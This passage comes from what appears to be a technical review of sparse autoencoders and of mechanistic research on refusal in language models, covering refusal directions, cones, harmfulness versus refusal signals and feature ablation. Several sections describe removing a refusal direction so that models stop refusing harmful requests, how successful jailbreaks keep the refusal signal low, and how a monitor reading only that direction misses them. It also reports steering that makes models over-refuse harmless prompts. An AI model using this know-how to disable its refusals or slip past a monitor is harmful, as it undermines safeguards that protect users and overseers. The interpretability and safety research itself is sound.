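The soft-frozen comparison is less damaging than it looks, because this baseline can still learn a good deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, so one that began perpendicular to a true feature could reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Learning the directions clearly helps, since the fully frozen versions explained only 58–60% of the variance and scored roughly 0.57–0.63 on the causal test, where the normal SAE scored 0.72–0.74. But on one probing test, in which researchers picked the single best feature for recognising a concept, a fully frozen decoder matched normal training (both scored 0.70). With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

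### Another random seed, another dictionary

If an SAE found the features that a model uses, a second training run should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. For an MLP in Pythia 160M, 42% of the features in one dictionary had a close match in the other, compared with 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, so any single run misses interpretable features that another would find.

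Across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of features appeared in only one dictionary. Dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger and more when they were trained longer. SAEs with the older ReLU design overlapped more than TopK SAEs. The disagreement between runs is odd given the results on artificial data, where TopK recovered nearly everything in the easy version, so two runs would have had to overlap almost completely. Real activity evidently lacks some of the properties that made that version easy.

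Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, much higher than the overlaps above, though they used a smaller dictionary and compared only the decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the second group was smaller.

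Removing a random set of stable features damaged both reconstruction and prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were rarer and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. These averages don't show whether stable features also matter more for rare behaviours, because a feature that matters only when a model refuses would add little to either measure on ordinary text.

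Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differed. In that region, a training run seems to choose one of several possible sets of axes. This choice can change the order of an interaction. Take two perpendicular directions in a plane and let a and b be the activity's positions along them. A second dictionary might use axes turned by 45 degrees, with positions u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. Multiplying these gives

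uv = (a² − b²)/2

If a score depends on uv, a researcher using the second dictionary finds an interaction between u and v, while one using the first finds separate effects of a and b and no interaction. If a and b are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the additive share is 0 in the second dictionary and 1 in the first, for the same model and the same behaviour. (SAE strengths can't be negative, so a real dictionary might need two entries for each axis.) Researchers who measure interactions in a single SAE should therefore repeat the measurement on SAEs trained with other seeds.

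### Structure that a single direction misses

Some of the instability and error may arise because parts of a model's activity don't have the form that SAEs assume. The best-known example is that some models represent the days of the week in a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used SAEs to search automatically for features that need more than one dimension and found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer questions such as which day is two days after Monday.

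Circles have a direct connection to interactions. If a model adds days by rotating a point on a circle, the new position depends on products of the old coordinates:

cos(p + q) = cos p cos q − sin p sin q

Here p is the angle for the starting day and q is the angle for the number of days to add. How much each contributes depends on the other. A rotation would require this mathematically, but a model could reach the same answers another way, such as by memorising combinations.

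Whether the weekdays form a circle is now disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines whether activity that falls between two weekdays has moved around a ring, or whether the context has shifted the representations of all seven days. To separate the two, it takes nearly 33,000 passages that end in a weekday, substitutes each of the seven days in turn, and subtracts the average of the seven results. If the weekdays turn out to be seven separate directions, like spokes, one-dimensional features could represent them, which would weaken the case against single directions.

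Multidimensional features may not be a serious problem for interpretability. A 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread distinguishes features being one-dimensional from features behaving linearly in the mathematical sense. According to the note, most methods could adapt to features with several dimensions, while a failure of linearity would send researchers "back to the drawing board". On this view, a circle representing the days of the week can still be one term in a sum, but it takes two numbers to describe instead of one.

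Hierarchies of concepts are another difficulty. The directions for "dog" and "cat" may overlap, for example, while both are perpendicular to the direction for "animal". *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) built artificial data with this structure and found that existing SAEs, including some designed for hierarchies, distorted it. It proposes an encoder that picks the feature that best matches the activity, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left.

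In the toy autoencoder from the introduction, the ordinary encoder left an error of (0.5, 0.5) for the activity (3, 1). The stepwise encoder would first pick (1, 0) with a strength of 3, leaving (0, 1), and then pick (0, 1) with a strength of 1, leaving no error. The decoder is a plain sum in both cases, so some apparent failures of additivity may occur because the encoder did not find the right terms. However, the larger experiments in *From Flat to Hierarchical* used models that process images, so the size of this effect in language models is unclear.

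SAEs also contain many features that aren't sparse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported features in GPT-2 that were active on 20–40% of tokens, some of which tracked position in the text. It also reported pairs of features that pointed in opposite directions, and conjectured that these were a symptom of failed optimisation. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features, which they defined as active on more than 10% of tokens, are an accident of training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activity and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned few dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse features, the new SAE learned dense features again.

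The model's activity therefore seems to contain signals that are nearly always on. A quantity such as position can be above or below average, but SAE strengths can't be negative, so the SAE represents it with a pair of opposite entries. Engels suggests that such signals may also account for part of the reconstruction error.

Two types of dense feature are relevant to interactions, and the first changes its meaning with the context. One pair of these features in the middle of Gemma 2 2B distinguished casino facts from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and asked a second language model which side of the pair the new text resembled. For the pairs with the most successful steering, the second model was undecided in 2–5% of cases when it saw examples from the same article and in 53–80%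 when it saw examples from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the pairs have a general meaning too abstract for anyone to recognise. If they don't, each pair's direction is fixed but its effect depends on the surrounding features, as the view that behaviour comes from complex interactions would predict.

The second type helps to control how certain the model is about the next token. The last layers divide the residual stream vector by a measure of its length before converting it into scores. A feature can lengthen this vector in a direction that has little direct effect on the scores, and so shrink the contribution of every other feature. When Sun and colleagues ablated one pair of this kind, the model became more certain, but the effect was much smaller when they held the divisor constant. This interaction is multiplicative and built into the architecture. Because it mostly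 rescales scores, its apparent size may depend on the output scale the researcher uses.

### Adding interactions to the decoder

PolySAE is the most direct attempt to build interactions into a dictionary. As the introduction explained, it adds terms for pairs and triples of features to the decoder:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖdᵢⱼₖ

The pair term adds a direction dᵢⱼ in proportion to the product of the two features' strengths, so it disappears if either feature is off. The learned λs set how much the pair and triple terms contribute. If both λs are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE.

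A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own direction. Koromilas and colleagues instead compute a small number of weighted sums of the strengths, typically 64. They square these sums for the pair terms and cube them for the triples, and each result has a learned direction. Squaring produces the products automatically:

(u₁f₁ + u₂f₂)² = u₁²f₁² + 2u₁u₂f₁f₂ + u₂²f₂²

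All the pairs thus share 64 directions, and in GPT-2 the extra terms increase the size of the SAE by only about 3%. But two of the three terms on the right involve a single feature, so the new decoder can model a nonlinear response to one feature as well as combine two. An improvement therefore needn't come from interactions between features.

The gain in classification averaged 8% but varied widely. With TopK training, the score rose from 67.1 to 77.9 in GPT-2 but only from 67.7 to 68.4 in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model in the study. If products of features made up a substantial part of the activity, the new decoder should also have reconstructed it more accurately, but it usually didn't. Its reconstruction error was lower than the ordinary SAE's in three of twelve comparisons, the same in two, and higher in seven. The share of loss recovered hardly changed.

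Koromilas and colleagues offer three further arguments that the pair terms capture real composition. First, the strength of a learned interaction barely correlates (0.06) with how often the two features occur together, whereas the covariance of ordinary SAE features correlates strongly with it (0.82), so PolySAE isn't merely memorising common pairs. But random interaction weights would also have a correlation near zero, so the result doesn't show that the learned weights are meaningful.

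Next, they had a language model rate 70,000 of the stronger pairs on how well each interaction matched the combined concept. About 12% scored above 0.9. Some examples are persuasive, such as "coffee" and "star" for Starbucks. However, the near-random dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also scored well with an automated judge, so the 12% would be more informative if compared with the result for a PolySAE with scrambled interactions.

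The last argument comes from a steering experiment. Adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" to GPT-2's activity made it name the Keystone XL pipeline, while an ordinary SAE's directions made it name a different pipeline. PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 such concepts. But the researchers added only the sum of the two directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, without the interaction term. If anything, the experiment shows that a plain sum can produce a combined concept when the two directions are good.

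The simplest explanation is that the flexible decoder helps the encoder learn cleaner features. That is useful, but it is weak evidence about interactions in the model. Even a successful pair term would describe only how features make up the activity at one layer. Later layers could still combine the same features differently when they produce a refusal.

### Does anyone need a dictionary?

Dictionaries became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and in the study that introduced the method, which used a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a modern open model, have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since many neurons can be positive or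 negative. About 7% of poles have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings. He describes the essay as an informal working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how broadly one defines a single job and whether weak activations count.

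The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer measurements from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each token's chosen experts raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons were also enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage or in random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

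Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Both sides can be right about this neuron, because it activates on a strange mixture of texts but has one simple function when judged by what it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap have also used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models.

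*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a critical reply to Cammarata, applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation with that many parts would hardly be simple, even if each part were readable. The post also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one permanently active expert out of their count. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

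Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features in a way that depends on context. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also provides some counterevidence from an older vision model, AlexNet, whose neurons explained it less well than its principal components did. This result may have little bearing on current language models, since Cammarata attributes the messy neurons of another early vision network to flaws in its architecture.

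In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. She expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not into MLP neurons, because packing them everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, dictionaries would be useful for the residual stream but mostly unnecessary for MLPs.

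That would weaken the case for dictionaries considerably. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector, so the neurons in an MLP reconstruct its output with no error. The set of neurons also doesn't depend on the random seed used to train a dictionary. Several problems in this section would therefore disappear for MLPs. Researchers would still need some way to describe the residual stream, which also contains the attention heads' outputs.

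An exact sum of neuron outputs would still leave the question of order open, because it only describes what enters the residual stream. In many current models, a neuron's activation is a product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. If one sum responds to dangerous topics and the other to requests for instructions, the neuron is active mainly when both are present. Such a neuron would be easy to describe, and its contribution would count as a separate effect if the units are neurons, but as an interaction if the units are the two features it reads.

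Redundancy creates a similar ambiguity. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. Each neuron might add a little evidence, with the answer changing once the total falls below a threshold. Or some neurons might act as backups, so that removing one has no effect until the others are gone too. The neurons could be equally easy to interpret in both cases, and telling the two apart requires experiments that change several neurons together.

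## Steering experiments: is refusal one direction or several?

The best-known evidence that refusal is simple comes from experiments that change one direction in a model's activations and leave the rest alone. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In every model, they found a single direction that they could remove to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, or add to make it refuse harmless ones.

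### The single-direction result

To find such a direction, researchers run a model on harmful and harmless requests, record the residual stream at the same point each time, and subtract one average from the other:

r = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

The direction r is a difference of means between two groups of requests, so whatever the groups have in common cancels out. What remains includes differences in topic or style that have nothing to do with refusing. Ablating r sets the component of the model's activity along r to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged.

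The two tests support each other. Ablation might stop a model from refusing by damaging it in some general way, but that wouldn't explain why adding the same direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues still describe their result as an "existence proof" and leave open what the direction means.

Later work suggests that r contains more than refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that removing r lowered seven models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 3 to 8 points. Removing a direction they found by optimisation instead of subtraction lowered scores by only about 2 to 4 points. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem for a different behaviour, a small Qwen model declining questions because it doesn't know the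 answer. The difference of means for that behaviour also reflected the topic of the questions and how current their subject was.

Strong steering can also push a model far outside its normal range. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) avoided this by using small doses, scaled to the shift that harm-related wording causes in a model's activity. In eight models, inserting such wording made refusal more likely, and subtracting the direction undid 41% to 92% of the increase. Adding the direction to the original texts raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points. Halving the dose always reduced the effect, and random directions of the same length moved refusal by at most 2 points.

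Subtracting this direction removed only part of the increase, even though the dose was larger than the average shift. If the wording acted only through this direction, the subtraction should have removed roughly the whole increase. Some of the effect probably takes other routes through the network, although the size of the shift may also vary from text to text.

One of these experiments comes close to testing whether effects add. If they do, a fixed dose should change refusal by the same amount whatever else the text contains. In Qwen3.5-4B, subtracting a dose from texts with harm-related wording lowered refusal by 8.0 points, and adding the same dose to neutrally worded versions raised it by 8.6. The two changes are similar, but each is uncertain by about 4 points either way. The comparison also varied only the wording, so it doesn't test whether the direction interacts with other features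 of the text, such as a fictional frame.

### Cones and independent directions

If refusal had exactly one direction, a search for others should fail. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions with two properties: adding more of the direction makes refusal steadily more likely, and removing it ends the refusal of harmful requests while barely changing the answers to harmless ones. They then looked for whole families of such directions, made by mixing N perpendicular vectors:

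r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative

The mixtures form a cone, which for two vectors is the quarter of a plane between them. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 model tested. The effect weakened as the dimension grew, because removing a direction sampled from the cone was more likely to do little. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their residual streams also have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14B model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

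A cone does not by itself rule out a single mechanism. Suppose the later layers use only one number, the projection of the activations onto a direction v, and the model refuses when this number is high. Adding a vector of length α along another direction u raises the number by α × cos(u, v), so adding enough of any direction with a positive cosine similarity to v will cause refusal.

Ablation is a harder test. If the refusal signal is a vector of length s along v, removing u leaves a signal of

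s × (1 − cos²(u, v))

In a five-dimensional cone with v at its centre, each edge has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with v, so removing one edge leaves 80% of the signal along v. If refusal depended on a single mechanism, adding any direction in the cone would easily cause it, but removing one direction would rarely prevent it. Removing many of these directions individually did prevent refusal, so the ablation results are better evidence for several mechanisms than the addition results are. They aren't conclusive, because losing a fifth of the signal could be enough to take some requests below the threshold for refusal.

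Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the directions work independently. Removing one direction at a single layer cannot change the activity along a perpendicular direction at that layer, but it can change what later layers compute. When the researchers removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, activity along the difference of means also became weaker in later layers. Removing the difference of means likewise weakened later activity along the other direction.

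They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if removing either one leaves the other equally present in the activity at every layer considered:

cos(x, μ) = cos(x after removing λ, μ), and the same with λ and μ exchanged

The search found several directions that approximately met this criterion relative to both the difference-of-means direction and each other. Directions found later had weaker effects, but still much stronger ones than random directions.

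Two directions are representationally independent if removing one does not change how strongly the model represents the other. Such directions can still interact to produce a refusal. For example, a model might refuse only when both directions are strongly active (a logical AND), even though removing one leaves the other unchanged.

Removing several directions together gives more direct evidence about how they combine. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed independent directions from Gemma 2 2B, each additional direction made refusals rarer. Removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference of means, and further gains were small. Removing several differences of means from different layers brought no such improvement. The researchers describe the gains from independent directions as additive and take them as evidence that the directions capture different aspects of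 refusal.

The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The gains may have shrunk because the later directions were weaker or because few refusals were left to prevent, and neither explanation requires an interaction. They may also have shrunk because any one of several directions can cause refusal without the others, as in a logical OR. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to remove the directions in different combinations, whereas this experiment enlarged a single set one direction at a time.

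It is also unclear whether the model normally uses these directions. All of them were found by optimising towards the same target answers, which could have found mechanisms that play no part in ordinary refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially optimised input text could suppress one of the independent directions. This is some evidence that the model uses that direction, but such text is unlike ordinary input.

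### Harmfulness and refusal

A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may represent the harm and not the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, point out that researchers often assume one direction represents both. With the same requests, the difference of means gives a harmfulness direction when the activity is recorded at the end of the user's instruction, and a refusal direction when it is recorded just before the reply.

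*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering along the harmfulness direction can lead a model to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model may refuse an instruction it internally judges to be harmless.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in five model families. The split is clearer in some layers than in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers could easily conclude that there was one direction.

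Chua and colleagues then measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in a late layer during successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusal training. Ordinary harmful requests activated both signals. In one type of jailbreak, the harmfulness signal stayed high and the refusal signal was low. Another type showed the reverse, and the model complied even though the refusal signal was high.

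This result shows that the refusal direction can be active at the end of a prompt without a refusal following. A model can't strictly need both signals to refuse, because adding the refusal direction to a harmless request is enough to cause a refusal. The result seems to suggest that both are needed, but the sample contains only jailbreaks that worked, so it leaves out any prompt on which a high refusal signal alone led to refusal.

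### Eleven kinds of refusal

Most of these experiments compare dangerous requests with safe ones, but models decline for other reasons too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do, including requests that treat it as a person, and two concern questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last comes from a test of over-refusal, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound similar.

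This definition of refusal is broad, so we should expect some variety among the categories. The classifier that scored the responses sometimes counted a request for more information as a refusal, for example when a user asked where to take a friend for dinner.

#### How similar are the directions?

Joad and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each category. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and over-refusal. Repeating the calculation with different prompts from the same category gave similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing abilities or information.

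Topic doesn't seem to explain the differences either, since every category covered many subjects. Joad and colleagues also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. When they rebuilt a safety direction from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals citing those limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewritings of safety prompts had no measurable effect, and three that went the other way produced small shifts.

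A cosine similarity of 0.5 could come from a shared baseline rather than a refusal component that the categories share. Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts as their baseline, which creates similarity by itself. Let a and b be the averages for two kinds of refused request and c the average for the harmless pool. If a, b and c are perpendicular to each other and equally long, a and b have a cosine similarity of 0, but a − c and b − c have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5.

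Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own controls. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic: one that the model should refuse for safety reasons, one that it should decline because it can't know the answer, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the directions for safety and for missing knowledge had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. This is better evidence for a shared component, although carefully matched prompts may understate the variety of real refusals.

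Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between them. These values follow geometrically from the cosine similarity, so they aren't additional evidence. Their classifier results are more informative. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, while one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

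The difference between the two kinds was clearest in the last layers. When Son and colleagues converted the directions into scores for words, the shared part raised the scores of "sorry" and "regret", and the difference between the directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". They suggest that a model first selects refusal and then specifies the reason.

#### Why equal steering effects are weak evidence

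Joad and colleagues steered each model along all 11 directions and found nearly identical effects on whether it refused. They describe the directions as a shared control knob. The test set contained 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At the steering strengths used in the main results, every direction made Gemma refuse 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of the harmless ones.

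A model in this state refuses nearly everything. Its accuracy was about 50%, the same as a program that declined every request. When all 11 directions push a model to its maximum refusal rate, any differences between their effects are hidden. The one-number model described earlier predicts this result for any direction that has a positive cosine similarity with v, even if the direction is unrelated to how the model normally refuses that category.

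The directions' effects differed more at lower strengths. At one intermediate setting, Gemma refused between 47% and 100% of the harmless prompts, depending on the direction. Safety directions reached the ceiling at lower strengths than directions for missing abilities or information. The one-number model would predict this if v lay closer to the safety directions. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests was an exception even at the highest reported strength, leaving both refusal rates at about 50%.

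A fairer comparison uses two directions that cause the same number of correct refusals without reaching the ceiling. Steering Gemma with SAE features provides one such pair, the directions for inappropriate topics and for questions without a definite answer. With either direction, Gemma refused 77% of the prompts it should refuse, but it also refused 49% and 59% of the harmless prompts, respectively. With 100 prompts in each group, the 10-point gap could easily be chance. The result is compatible with a single shared control over refusal, but the sample is too small to establish one.

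The directions also differed in what the model said when it refused. When the researchers asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for humanising requests replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it didn't understand. Gemma cited its own limits in all 25 refusals along the humanising direction, and safety or ethics in all 25 along the direction for inappropriate topics. The pattern was less clear in Llama. So although the directions look interchangeable when we measure only whether the model refuses, they look much less so when we also compare the reasons it gives.

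#### What ablation showed

Removing directions gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues removed each category's direction and counted how many prompts, across all categories, the model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 1% | 14% | 0% |
| Most effective single category | 74% | 39% | 14% |
| Mixed direction, as reported | 87% | 70% | 81% |
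| Average over directions that sample all categories equally | 35% | 38% | 46% |

Joad and colleagues conclude from the first three rows that directions built from single categories transfer poorly, while a mixed direction captures a shared core. The last row, from the paper's appendix, complicates this conclusion. The reported mixed figures match each model's best result among several ways of choosing prompts, and Qwen's 87% matches the result for a direction built from one safety dataset. Some single directions clearly have a broad effect, but mixing the categories doesn't reliably produce them.

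Poor transfer also doesn't prove that each category has its own mechanism. In the one-number model, removing a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to v leaves 75% of the refusal signal. A single mechanism could therefore produce near-identical steering effects at high strength and very uneven ablation effects.

Another result is harder to reconcile with a single direction. Removing one safety-derived direction from Gemma reduced refusal to 0–15% in the safety and over-refusal categories, but only from 100% to 34–45% for requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. The remaining refusals evidently depend on something that the safety direction doesn't capture.

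#### The shared core and its tail

To explain how different directions could have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used published SAEs for Gemma and Llama. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered. Steering with the average direction of the top ten features again increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Steering with random features had much weaker effects.

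They then rebuilt each category's direction as a weighted sum of its refusal features, reaching average cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. A similarity of 0.97 leaves 6% of a direction's squared length unexplained, and 0.85 leaves 28%. Some match is expected, because the same contrast between refused and answered prompts was used to define the directions and select the features. The match also doesn't show whether the features' effects on refusal are additive.

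The features overlapped heavily between categories. Joad and colleagues took the 1,000 top-ranked features for each category, out of 16,384 in the dictionary, and found that nearly 900 appeared in all 11 lists. The rest were more specialised. In the middle layer they studied, the number of features found in only one list ranged from 1 for over-refusal to 87 for a set of safety requests.

This supports a shared core, but that core contains nearly 900 features, far more than a few. Many of them may matter little, since a feature can enter the list by being active only slightly more often on refused prompts. Using the same harmless prompts as the baseline for each list probably also increases the overlap. Measuring the overlap between lists from unrelated contrasts with that baseline would show by how much.

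Some of the shared features also seemed to mean different things in different categories. A language model labelled the features from example prompts. It associated one feature with missing or external content when given prompts from all the datasets, but with malware and the exposure of private information when given only prompts about crimes. The feature's role may depend on context, which would suggest interactions among features, or the labels may just reflect which examples the labelling model was given.

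### Control is not the same as cause

For the models and requests that researchers tested, changing the activity along one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off. This does not show what normally makes that activity high or, in particular, whether harmfulness, fictional framing and other features contribute to it additively.

Suppose a model refuses only when five features are all present. An early layer computes this AND and writes the result along one direction, which later layers read. Removing the direction would end all refusals and adding it would make the model refuse anything, so the model would pass both of Arditi and colleagues' tests. Yet an AND of five features has an additive share of only 16% when each is present half the time. A model that added up evidence from the five features would pass the same tests, because steering bypasses the computation that writes to the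 direction.

Real models do have such upstream computation. Arditi and colleagues identified attention heads that write to the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) studied a compliant-persona direction that suppresses refusal. If this direction worked by cancelling the refusal direction, the two should point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity near −1, but the similarity was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. The persona therefore seems to act mainly by changing what later layers compute. The angle between the two directions doesn't show whether the persona's effect adds to that of a request's harmfulness or depends on it.

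Finding several refusal directions is not evidence that they interact. Two directions could each raise the log-odds of refusal by a fixed amount, with no interaction on that scale. Wollschläger and colleagues' cones and Joad and colleagues' 11 categories count against a single direction, but they are compatible with several directions whose effects add together.

How much this matters depends on what the refusal direction is used for. A safeguard that makes a model refuse more often only needs a direction that controls refusal, provided that steering along it doesn't also make the model refuse harmless requests. A monitor that reads the refusal direction also depends on the model's earlier computation to produce the refusal signal. In some of the jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues studied, the refusal signal was low even though the harmfulness signal was high, so a monitor that read only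 the refusal direction would have missed them.

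## Feature ablation experiments: does refusal depend on pairs of features?

Steering experiments show that one direction can control refusal, but the activity along that direction may come from many features. With sparse autoencoders, researchers can amplify or remove individual features and measure how often the model refuses. Researchers can also remove several features together and check whether the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

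### One feature can raise refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model. They noted which features were active while it refused one dangerous request, amplified the candidates, and found several that made the model refuse more often. They used the one with the strongest and most consistent effect for their main tests. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, did much the same with new SAEs for the Qwen3 models, using one feature per model. Both groups tested on WildGuard, which includes disguised requests, and XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

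| Model and test | Unsafe prompts refused, before → after | Safe prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, WildGuard | 58% → 96% | 6% → 68% |
| Phi-3 Mini, XSTest | 91% → 94% | 22% → 46% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WildGuard | 26% → 40% | 4% → 18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, XSTest | 60% → 76% | 4% → 10% |
| Qwen3-4B, WildGuard | 41% → 55% | 4% → 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, XSTest | 69% → 95% | 3% → 52% |

Amplifying the Phi-3 feature affected more than refusal. At the amplification shown in the table, the model's accuracy fell from 69% to 36% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 83% to 36% on school mathematics problems. The model refused none of these questions, so refusals don't explain the drop. Either the feature has other functions in the model, or amplification this strong causes general damage.

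A control experiment by He and colleagues suggests that general damage to the models is a real possibility. When they steered with a random feature, the Qwen models refused almost no unsafe prompts. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so garbled text would count as compliance. The choice of feature clearly matters, but steering with even a random feature at this strength seems to disrupt the models.

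Neither study tested whether the feature's effect simply adds to those of other features, and O'Brien and colleagues explicitly leave open whether such features work in isolation. If the feature added a fixed amount to the log-odds of refusal, the change in log-odds should be similar in every row of the table for a given model. For Qwen3-4B, it ranges from about 0.6 for unsafe WildGuard prompts to about 3.5 for safe XSTest prompts. An interaction could explain this range, but so could large differences between prompts within a group. If the model is almost certain to refuse some prompts and almost certain to answer the rest, adding even a sizeable fixed amount to each prompt's log-odds will barely change the group's refusal rate.

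### Harm features feed refusal features

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for the features behind refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They listed influential features for each of seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on every list, much like the shared core that Joad and colleagues reported. Yeo and colleagues call these the refusal features and treat the rest, which vary by category, as harm features.

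In Llama, suppressing the harm features barely changed refusal when the refusal features were held at their normal values. When the refusal features were free to change, suppressing the harm features reduced the refusal features' activity by 51%, compared with 19% for suppressing random sets of features 100 times larger. In Gemma, the figures were 48% and 5%. This suggests that harm features activate refusal features, which then produce the refusal. But harm features don't fully account for the refusal features' activity, about half of which remained even though the suppression was stronger than simply removing the harm features. In Gemma, harm features may also affect refusal directly.

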